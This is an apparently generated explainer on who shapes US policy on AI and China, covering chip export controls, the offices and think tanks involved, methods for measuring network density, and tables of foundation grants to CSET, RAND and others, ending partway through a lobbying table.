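# The overlap of AI companies, think tanks and officials in US policy on AI and China

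## Who makes US policy on AI and China, and what has it decided?

The US government uses rules, spending programmes and diplomacy to try to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and to keep advanced computing away from the Chinese military. Since 2022 its main tool has been export controls, which are rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or forbid the sale. A handful of executive branch offices write these rules, and Congress oversees them. AI companies, chip makers and research institutes supply the government with arguments, data and often staff.

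The people in and around government who make US policy on AI and China often share funders, fellowships, former employers and advisory posts. Did those ties narrow the range of views considered on export controls and on racing China, or did people who already agreed end up working together?

### Why the policy is mostly about chips

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are so many steps that developers use chips that do many multiplications at once, which are much faster for this work than ordinary processors. A company training a leading model links tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires more arithmetic. People in the field call this computing capacity "compute".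 Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan.

Advanced chips should be easier for a government to control than ideas or code, because they are physical goods that very few firms can make. President Biden's National Security Council staff also had a stronger reason to restrict chips, because they assumed that AI capability would grow exponentially with computing power and that a small early restriction would therefore have a large effect later. This account comes from the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) history of Biden's China policy, which draws on interviews with thirty-three former officials. Those officials were describing their own work, so the history is better evidence of what they believed than of whether they were right.

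*Recursive Self-Denial*, a note published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates that strictly enforcing export controls and ending licences for one powerful Nvidia chip would give the US twelve times as much compute as Chinese firms can use in 2027, rather than six times. Under the same policy, the estimated advantage in 2030 ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how many good chips China learns to make. Much of the argument in Washington is about how many that will be.

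AI progress also depends on factors other than computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the Nvidia H800, a chip designed to comply with the earlier US limits.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can put a foreign firm on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence to sell to that firm. It can also require a licence for every sale to a given country of products with specified technical properties, or write privately to a single company to tell it that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*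 (2026) says that Commerce sends these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking tools to China, that the government does not publish them, and that broader public rules often follow.

The key technical property of an AI chip is its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the 2023 rules, a chip that scores 4,800 or more is subject to export controls whatever its other properties. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000.

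Most of these chips never pass through the United States, so BIS claims authority over them under the foreign direct product rule, which has two tests. A foreign-made item meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is. The destination test depends on where the item is going or who will receive it. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a Chinese buyer. The chip meets the product test because the foundry, like practically every advanced foundry, uses American design software and machines. It meets the destination test because the buyer is in China, so the Taiwanese seller needs a licence from Washington. For advanced AI chips the destination test covers the whole world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's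 client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The offices

BIS issues the rules but seldom decides them alone. The National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, brings the departments together and takes their disputes to cabinet level and the president. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises on the technology and worked with the NSC on the 2022 controls. The Pentagon assesses what the Chinese military could do with a given chip and reviews licence applications with the State and Energy departments. Separately, the Treasury limits American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI under an order Biden issued in August 2023.

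Congress funds BIS and wrote the law the agency acts under. It questions officials in hearings such as the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. It can also put a chip limit into statute, which no president can then drop without going back to Congress.

These offices have disagreed, sometimes sharply. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2021 and 2022 the NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted tough chip controls, while Commerce, the US Trade Representative and especially the Treasury were more cautious. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. The Treasury later changed sides. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the NSC wrote the November 2026 rule, the toughest of President Trump's second term, and Commerce issued it. Who runs an office is a much better guide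 to its position than which office it is.

The 2022 dispute still divides the field. One side wants to deny China advanced AI chips, and the other wants American firms to sell chips there so that China stays dependent on them.

### The companies and the think tanks

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They need vast amounts of compute, as do the Chinese developers they compete with. Nvidia sells the chips that provide it, and can lose a sale when an export licence is refused. Rhodium Group names Anthropic as the leading corporate advocate of tighter export controls and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as their leading opponent. Both have a commercial interest in the position they take, though this doesn't mean that either is wrong.

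A think tank is a research institute that tries to influence policy. It offers analysis, draft proposals and people who know a subject well enough to take a government job. Officials, congressional staff and journalists use the work and mostly pay nothing for it. Foundations, companies, wealthy individuals and government agencies pay. So a think tank has to satisfy two audiences, and only one of them writes cheques. The institutes that matter most here are:

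- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University since 2019, which studies AI, chips and national security and worked on chip controls before the Biden administration took office.
- RAND, a large research organisation that dates from the 1940s and does much of its work under contract to the US government, the military above all.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute specialising in defence and security strategy.
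- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bigger and older Washington institute that covers most of foreign policy.
- The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership body in New York that also publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.
- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which studies diplomacy and conflict and takes no institutional positions.
- The Institute for Progress, a small and much younger Washington group that works on science, innovation and, increasingly, AI.

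### What Washington has decided

- May 2019: BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, on the Entity List.
- May and August 2020: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei.
- December 2020: BIS added SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and the tools for making such chips.
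- 17 October 2023: BIS redrew the technical limits and caught chips, the H800 among them, that Nvidia had designed to fit under the old ones.
- 2 December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, along with more chipmaking tools and 140 more entities.
- January 2025: In Biden's last days BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights, or learned numbers, of some AI models.
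- April 2025: The Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- July and August 2025: The administration let Nvidia sell the H20 after all, for a 15 per cent share of the revenue.
- December 2025 and January 2026: Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the government, and BIS began to review applications case by case.
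- 12 June 2026: The government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: It relaxed those controls, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported.
- 19 November 2026: BIS began to require licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

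The June order differed from the others because it concerned an American company's software and was not aimed at a particular Chinese buyer. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter imposing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which took a leading AI product off the world market for over two weeks. The company said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safety limits, and called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security thinks the most likely basis is the 2018 act. If so, Commerce applied a tool to a chatbot that it had been using on chip shipments.

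The November rule deals with an older problem, which is that Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. A seller anywhere now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to give companies based in China, or in other places under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million points of total processing performance. This threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of the frontier labs. Sites that operate as a single network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading customers across buildings. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exclusion for qualifying US-based buyers.

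Congress may go further within weeks. Lawmakers had moved to put three China measures into the annual defence bill by July, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a report from Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, retells Bloomberg's account of the terms:

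- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

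None of the three was law as of 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass. The H200 policy stands for now, though Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip to China.

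### What "racing" means

Racing means treating a lead over China in advanced AI as a goal that justifies developing AI faster or denying China technology. The term combines the claims that China is racing, that the United States should lead, and that speed should take priority over safety. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and people who accept one often reject another.

The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Jin and colleagues read Chinese policy documents and found that they tied open AI models to three aims: building a large community of developers, setting technical standards and depending less on foreign technology. They also counted how often developers made their own copies of language-model code around major US policy events. The rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This looks like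 a country preparing to be cut off, but it is also compatible with a country trying to win. The timing alone can't show that US policy caused the rise.

The view that the United States should lead is a judgement about national interest, and it leaves open how big the lead should be. The US previously aimed to keep China a couple of chip generations behind. The Carnegie Endowment says the Biden administration instead sought the largest lead possible, because enough older chips working together would soon match the newest ones for training AI. Huang can argue for selling chips to China and still want America in front, because he sees Chinese dependence on American compute as part of the lead.

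Neither claim implies that safety should yield to speed. As Rhodium Group describes it, Anthropic's position is that AI that can build its own successors may be dangerous enough to warrant speed limits at home, but that the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. On this view, tight controls on China are part of the case for going slower. Someone else could agree that China is racing and conclude that the two governments need a treaty. Anyone counting who agrees about "the race" has to separate these claims, or they will find a consensus among people who use the same word but agree on little else.

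## How could one tell that a network is dense and that it narrowed a debate?

The list of job titles usually offered as evidence that a clique runs AI policy can be accurate and still prove little, because senior officials in any specialised field tend to share some former employers. Showing that these connections changed which policies were considered is much harder than counting them, because it takes evidence about what people believed beforehand, who could reach the decision makers, and what happened when the staff changed.

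### Counting ties

A tie is a documented link between two people or institutions: a grant, a shared employer, a fellowship, a board seat or a job move. One can count shared employers using a table with a row for each person, a column for each institution and a 1 wherever the person worked there. The table below covers five people who worked on technology policy under President Biden, plus Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS.

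| | CSET | National Security Commission on AI | Biden administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tarun Chhabra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Saif Khan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben Buchanan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chris McGuire | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gina Raimondo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alan Estevez | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Congress created the commission in 2018 as a temporary body to advise on AI and national security. Matheny was a commissioner and McGuire was on its staff.

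Two people in the table are linked if they have at least one institution in common. Multiplying their rows column by column and adding up the results gives the number of institutions they share. With only the CSET and commission columns, the total for Matheny and McGuire is (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so they are linked. The total for Khan and McGuire is (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0, so they aren't. Doing this for every pair is the same as multiplying the table, as a matrix, by its own transpose.

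Density is the number of links that exist divided by the number that could exist. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so if m pairs are linked, the density is 2m/(n(n−1)). It ranges from 0, when no pairs are linked, to 1, when all of them are.

The first five people make ten pairs. Four of them worked at CSET, which links six of the pairs and gives a density of 0.60. Including the commission adds the link between Matheny and McGuire and raises the density to 0.70. Service in the Biden administration links all ten pairs. If Raimondo and Estevez are added, neither of whom had a post at CSET, CSET links only six of 21 pairs and the density based on those links drops to 0.29.

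| Ties counted | Five people | Seven people |
|---|---|---|
| CSET only | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/21 = 0.29 |
| CSET and the commission | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/21 = 0.33 |
| All three columns | 10/10 = 1.0 | 21/21 = 1.0 |

Every figure in this table describes the same few careers, but an analyst can make the network look dense by starting from CSET's former staff or sparse by adding cabinet secretaries. The analyst should therefore decide which roles to include before looking at anyone's CV. The group might be everyone whose office had to approve the October 2022 chip rule, or everyone who testified about it. The last row is an extreme case of the problem, because its seven people were selected for having served under Biden and their shared service is therefore not evidence of a dense network.

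A single shared employer also creates many links, since twenty people in a table who once worked at the same institute form 190 pairs. A common correction is to give each link a weight of 1/(k−1), where k is the number of people who worked at the institution. A link through an institute of 50 people then has a weight of 1/49, and a link through an administration with about 4,000 political appointees has a weight of 1/3,999. The much smaller weight for the administration seems about right, since most of those appointees never meet.

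A careful count also links two people who worked at the same institute only if their time there overlapped, since people who worked there five years apart may be strangers. The overlap also has to come before the decision it is supposed to explain. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) follows people who joined the AI industry after leaving government. A job someone took in 2025 can't have caused a rule written in 2022. The hope of such a job might have, but people rarely leave written evidence of such hopes.

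Density also doesn't show the shape of a network. Without the Biden column, McGuire is linked only to Matheny, and through him to the other three former CSET staff. There is no threshold above which a network counts as dense. Small groups usually score higher than big ones, because a person can have only so many colleagues. A density of 0.60 is therefore informative only when compared with that of a similar group, such as an equal number of officials and advisers who argued for selling chips to China.

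### What researchers have measured

As of December 2026 there appears to be no published network analysis of the people who make US AI policy. The nearest thing is *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which connects about 60 leading figures in AI development to around 40 organisations and describes the result as "small and dense", with OpenAI at its centre, but it maps the people who built the models. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive map of influence in Washington, a work of journalism that could help someone find ties. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project to chart companies, think tanks and government bodies, says its team had yet to see a map of the whole field. So anyone who calls the policy network dense is relying on an impression, or on an example about as small as the one above.

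Scholars have studied similar networks among US foreign policy officials. For their 2016 book *American Grand Strategy and Corporate Elite Networks*, van Apeldoorn and de Graaff collected the biographies of 30 cabinet members and other senior foreign policy officials from each of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations. They combined network analysis with process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to identify its causes. An earlier article, *Corporate elite networks and US post-cold war grand strategy* (2014), compares the same three administrations by their officials' corporate posts and ties to policy-planning bodies such as think tanks. It attributes the continuity in US strategy to the lasting dominance of internationally minded business, and some of the variation to differences in the policy-planning ties.

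Under the proposed mechanism, think tanks and foundations reach a pro-business consensus because they share so many people with large companies, and that consensus then influences policy. *US–China relations and the liberal world order* (de Graaff and van Apeldoorn, 2018) applies this explanation to Washington's handling of China.

This is the best available model for studying AI policy, but any similar study would share its main weakness. All three administrations had close corporate ties and kept roughly the same strategy, but all three also governed the world's strongest country after the Cold War. Because the corporate ties were always present, any effect they had is very hard to separate from the effects of everything else that was always present. The account also fits chip controls badly. A pro-business consensus should have favoured selling chips to China, but in 2022 the government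 chose a policy that cost Nvidia sales.

### How ties could narrow a debate

The classic account of expert influence does better here, because it doesn't assume that the experts serve business. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

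1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes what.
3. Standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid.
4. A common policy project.

The supporters of chip controls arguably meet most of this definition. They want the United States to stay ahead, think computing power drives AI capability, and want to deny China chips. It is doubtful, though, whether they share standards of validity. Nobody can check a forecast of China's chip output in 2030 until 2030. Atmospheric chemists, one of Haas's examples, had much better ways to settle an argument.

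Haas believed that political leaders turn to such groups when they are uncertain, especially after a shock. By explaining the problem and saying which options won't work, the experts can limit the choices, even though the politicians still make the final decision. This can happen without anyone suppressing a dissenting view, because an option that no adviser puts in a memo doesn't come up.

Hiring can have the same effect. An official who needs an expert quickly will often call a former colleague, who will often agree with the official. Haas observed that a community's influence lasts longer once its members hold government posts.

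People who share an office or a mailing list also tend to see the same information. *Networks of climate change* (2021), a research review, describes studies that found echo chambers in how climate policy organisations exchanged information. Haas added that social ties give a network's members moral support for unpopular beliefs and make those beliefs harder to recant later. These ties can widen a debate while the belief is a minority view and narrow it once the believers are in charge.

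Funding may also narrow a debate. A think tank that depends on one funder may avoid questions the funder would dislike, even if nobody tells it to. Such avoidance is almost impossible to document, because the evidence would be that certain reports were never written.

For AI, the most direct evidence about these routes comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four Europeans. The team did not approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed people a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

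Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Interviewees also described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China.

The study helps show where to look, but it can't show how much any of these routes matters. The sample was small and not random, and people given a list of mechanisms will tend to recognise the ones on it. Wei and colleagues counted influence as regulatory capture only if it came from industry and resulted in policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point. The study also covered only corporate influence, so it did not examine whether foundations or security think tanks were narrowing the debate. The work was done at RAND, with money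 from RAND's donors, while Jason Matheny was RAND's chief executive, though that tie is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked for corporate influence in news articles written around major AI events. It identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are easier to check than anonymous interviews, but they over-represent what journalists already find suspicious.

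Even a tightly knit group may fail to persuade anyone. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea of an epistemic community to AI researchers campaigning on issues such as autonomous weapons. He used five conditions for success drawn from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision makers.
- The field has respected data, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions.
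- They get involved early, or while the decision is still a technical one.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Density is somewhat relevant to access and unity, but almost irrelevant to the rest. The evidence behind such lists is also more limited than it looks. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research consisted of single case studies, narrowly focused on groups of scientists.

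### What else could explain the agreement

Even if an analyst shows that a group has many ties and that its members agree, the members may have agreed before they met. This is selection, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A former congressional staffer described it to Wei and colleagues, saying that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs".

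Press accounts often omit this possibility. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* notes Buchanan's role in the chip controls and mentions Anthropic's early 2025 letter asking the Trump administration to keep them. It then describes a pattern in which people with links to tech interests enter government and pursue what those interests want. The letter shows that Anthropic agreed with the policy more than two years after the government adopted it, but not who persuaded whom or whether anyone needed persuading.

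Selection is an alternative to the claim that ties changed people's minds, but it can still narrow a debate. If a funder backs only researchers who already favour export controls, and officials hear only from those researchers, the range of views shrinks even though everyone involved is sincere. Defenders of a network often rebut the charge that opinions were bought and assume they have also shown that the debate stayed broad. Critics make the opposite mistake when they take a narrow debate as proof that opinions were bought.

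The experts may also have agreed because they read the same evidence and drew the right conclusion. Scientists who studied the ozone layer came to agree because the chemistry was convincing. One test is whether people outside the network, with the same information and different funders, reached the same view. Haas suggested that members of a true epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if the facts undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Few people in Washington on either side of the chip dispute would meet this stricter standard, but it is still useful to check what each of them did when a prediction failed.

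Party politics can also sort people into camps. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) studied documents from 1998 to 2021 by more than 200 American think tanks. Think tanks cited others of the same ideology about five times as often as those on the opposite side. Congressional committees favoured left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones when Republicans were, after allowing for policy area and trends over time. Much of what looks like a closed network in Washington may therefore be ordinary partisanship.

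Party explains less than usual on chips, though, since Trump has both loosened Biden's controls and added to them. The data Kim and colleagues used also end before the chip controls began. Citations show whose work people used, which is weaker evidence than a record of whose advice they took.

### Four tests

Haas's method was to identify the members of a community, establish what they believed, trace what they did, find credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and consider other explanations. He also wanted comparisons with places where the community was absent and with the periods before and after it was active. For US policy on AI and China, this method reduces to four questions.

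1. Did positions vanish? List the distinct policies that people argued for in public before the network's members took office, and check which ones still had advocates and a hearing afterwards. On chips, the list would include denying China all advanced chips, restricting only military users, selling older models, negotiating limits with Beijing and leaving the market alone. Losing is different from vanishing. The Treasury's case against tough chip controls lost in 2022, but it got a hearing. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs describes three coalitions competing over multilateralism and China within the US foreign policy elite, which is already more variety than a single consensus would allow. If a position did disappear, the next thing to check is whether the evidence had turned against it.

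2. Did dissenters lack access? Useful records include witness lists, meeting logs, advisory committee rosters and the names of people who saw a rule in draft. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is an example of working from such a record, in this case the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. An empty chair is weak evidence, since the person may never have asked for it. A much stronger finding would be that experts with similar credentials sought meetings and only those on one side got them. Access also falls short of influence, because officials sometimes meet critics in order to say that they did.

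3. Did views track ties once prior beliefs are allowed for? Compare people who held similar views at the start, some of whom later took a grant, fellowship or job and some of whom did not. In a large enough group, one could estimate: later view = a + b × tie + c × earlier view. If b is close to zero, the ties picked people who already agreed. If b is large, the ties may have changed minds, though the people who took the job may already have been moving in that direction. *Networks of climate change* describes a Canadian study that asked whether an organisation's position in the policy network predicted its stance on issues such as oil sands. That is a similar question, but without a record of earlier views it can't separate influence from selection. The US chip debate has a further difficulty, which is that many of its participants published little before their first policy job. For a group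 of five or seven, the realistic method is to read what each person wrote, in order.

4. Did policy change when the people changed? If a network was holding a policy in place, the policy should weaken when its members leave. If newcomers without those ties keep it, something else was probably supporting it. *The transnationalist US foreign-policy elite in exile?* (2021) applied network analysis to Trump's first administration and found it disconnected from the policy-planning networks that had been central to its predecessors. The article links this to an apparent break with the old foreign policy consensus. That result fits the network account, but a new president brings new voters, donors and aims along with new staff. A change of personnel under the same president is better evidence, and better still is a case in which one office changed hands while the others did not.

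## Who pays for the research and the advocacy?

Grants are among the easiest ties to document. Large foundations publish theirs, some think tanks list their donors, and federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. These records show who paid whom, when, how much and for what stated purpose, but rarely whether a payment changed a conclusion.

### Coefficient Giving's grants

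Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the private donor that comes up most often in arguments about this network. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of this money goes to global health and farm animal welfare.

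Coefficient Giving's interest in AI grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money do the most good, and a fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. It has spent more than $580 million building a field of researchers who study that risk, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. It seldom declared China as the purpose of its grants. It files even a gift that helped start a China research centre at RAND under "potential risks from advanced AI".

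The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants to think tanks that work on AI and security. The amounts come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) and from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
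|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Founding support |
| CNAS | 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Extension of the founding grant |
| CNAS | 2022 | $5.15 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
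| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China centre, research |
| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Fellowships and research |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | General support |

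CSET depended on this money almost completely in its early years. When CSET announced the 2021 extension, it put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. If that total covers every donor, Coefficient Giving's $97 million made up as much as 97 per cent of it. The other supporters CSET thanked were the Hewlett Foundation, a university network and Georgetown itself.

The six gifts to RAND in the table add up to $39.5 million, but RAND is much bigger than CSET and does much of its work under government contract, so losing the money would hurt particular centres and programmes more than the whole organisation. Another philanthropic backer, the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, raised about $38 million for a joint effort by RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to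 METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend all six gifts to RAND. He had been CSET's founding director, and Open Philanthropy cited his earlier work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, when it explained the April 2023 gift. The funder selected someone whose judgement it already trusted and left the choice of projects to him. A donor could therefore shape an institution's work without asking for a particular report.

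The grants to CNAS were smaller and more specific. Open Philanthropy recommended the $5.15 million, or about $1.7 million a year, for AI policy and governance work. It records that the 2020 grant paid for projects by one researcher, Scharre. CNAS had already won a two-year grant in 2018 for a similar project, on AI and international security, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security*. The Carnegie Corporation, which made that grant, is a New York foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment.

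The newest large grant in the table went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies AI standards, the governance of computing power and international agreements. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, a copy of the funder's database entry, gives the amount as $11,510,081. That is more than three times as much per year as the CNAS grant, and because it is general support, the institute can choose how to spend it.

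### The donors' money in the labs

In 2017 Coefficient Giving gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. The funder's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.

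Anthropic is the more important case for chip policy, because it is the leading corporate advocate of tighter export controls. Moskovitz personally invested in its first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. By October 2023, Anthropic's four-member board included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance and had recommended gifts to RAND that year. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Matheny became a trustee of an Anthropic oversight body the same year. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

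Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from his Anthropic stake would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer is a good answer to the charge that he stood to get richer, but his philanthropy may still have an interest in Anthropic's success, since a charity that holds the shares has more to give away when they rise. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion when it listed in November.

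Another donor, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was an early investor in Anthropic through his family office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* (2025). He also gives to CSET. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write a White House statement of principles on AI, told Politico that Coefficient Giving was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt, who had built his own Washington network.

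### Who pays CSET now

CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists everyone who made a financial gift that year, in four bands.

| Size of gift | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Eric Schmidt, NobleReach Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple, Forterra, Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, Nvidia, Richard Danzig |

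CSET once relied on a single donor but had since found at least thirteen others. Coefficient Giving isn't listed, though CSET may still have been spending its earlier payments, because the 2021 agreement covered the years up to 2025.

The bands are too wide to show each donor's exact share, but they do set limits. The gifts came to at least about $2.45 million, the total if every donor gave the minimum for its band. Nvidia's share was at most 0.6 per cent, assuming it gave the most its band allows and everyone else gave the least. By the same method, Schmidt gave at most 30 per cent. Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, together gave at least 31 per cent, and probably a good deal more. These are shares of one year's gifts, not of CSET's budget.

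CSET therefore takes money from both sides of the chip dispute. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Schmidt and Google have both invested in the lab that argues hardest against such sales, though Google also competes with it. The amounts are far from equal, and Nvidia's gift is too small to act as a counterweight. Leidos and Forterra are defence contractors with an obvious interest in research on military AI but no straightforward interest in whether Nvidia gets its licences. Microsoft, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on the 2025 list.

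CSET invites companies, foundations and individuals to join its Forum, a membership programme for supporters who want closer contact with its experts. A company that gives less than $15,000 might get to know the researchers, though it is unlikely to buy a conclusion. Their conversations can be useful to both sides, and they never appear in footnotes.

Foundation grants to CSET have become smaller and more numerous. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $275,000 for general support of CSET over 12 months from October 2024. CSET's founding grant was 200 times as large. An institute that lives on grants this small has to return to its donors often and spend more time keeping them all content, though no single donor can close it.

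### Lobbying and elections

Companies can influence policy indirectly through think tanks, and they also pay lobbyists to do it directly. Anthropic and OpenAI did little lobbying a few years ago. Figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) show that their spending on federal lobbying has since risen quickly. The second-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the first-quarter figure.

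| | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
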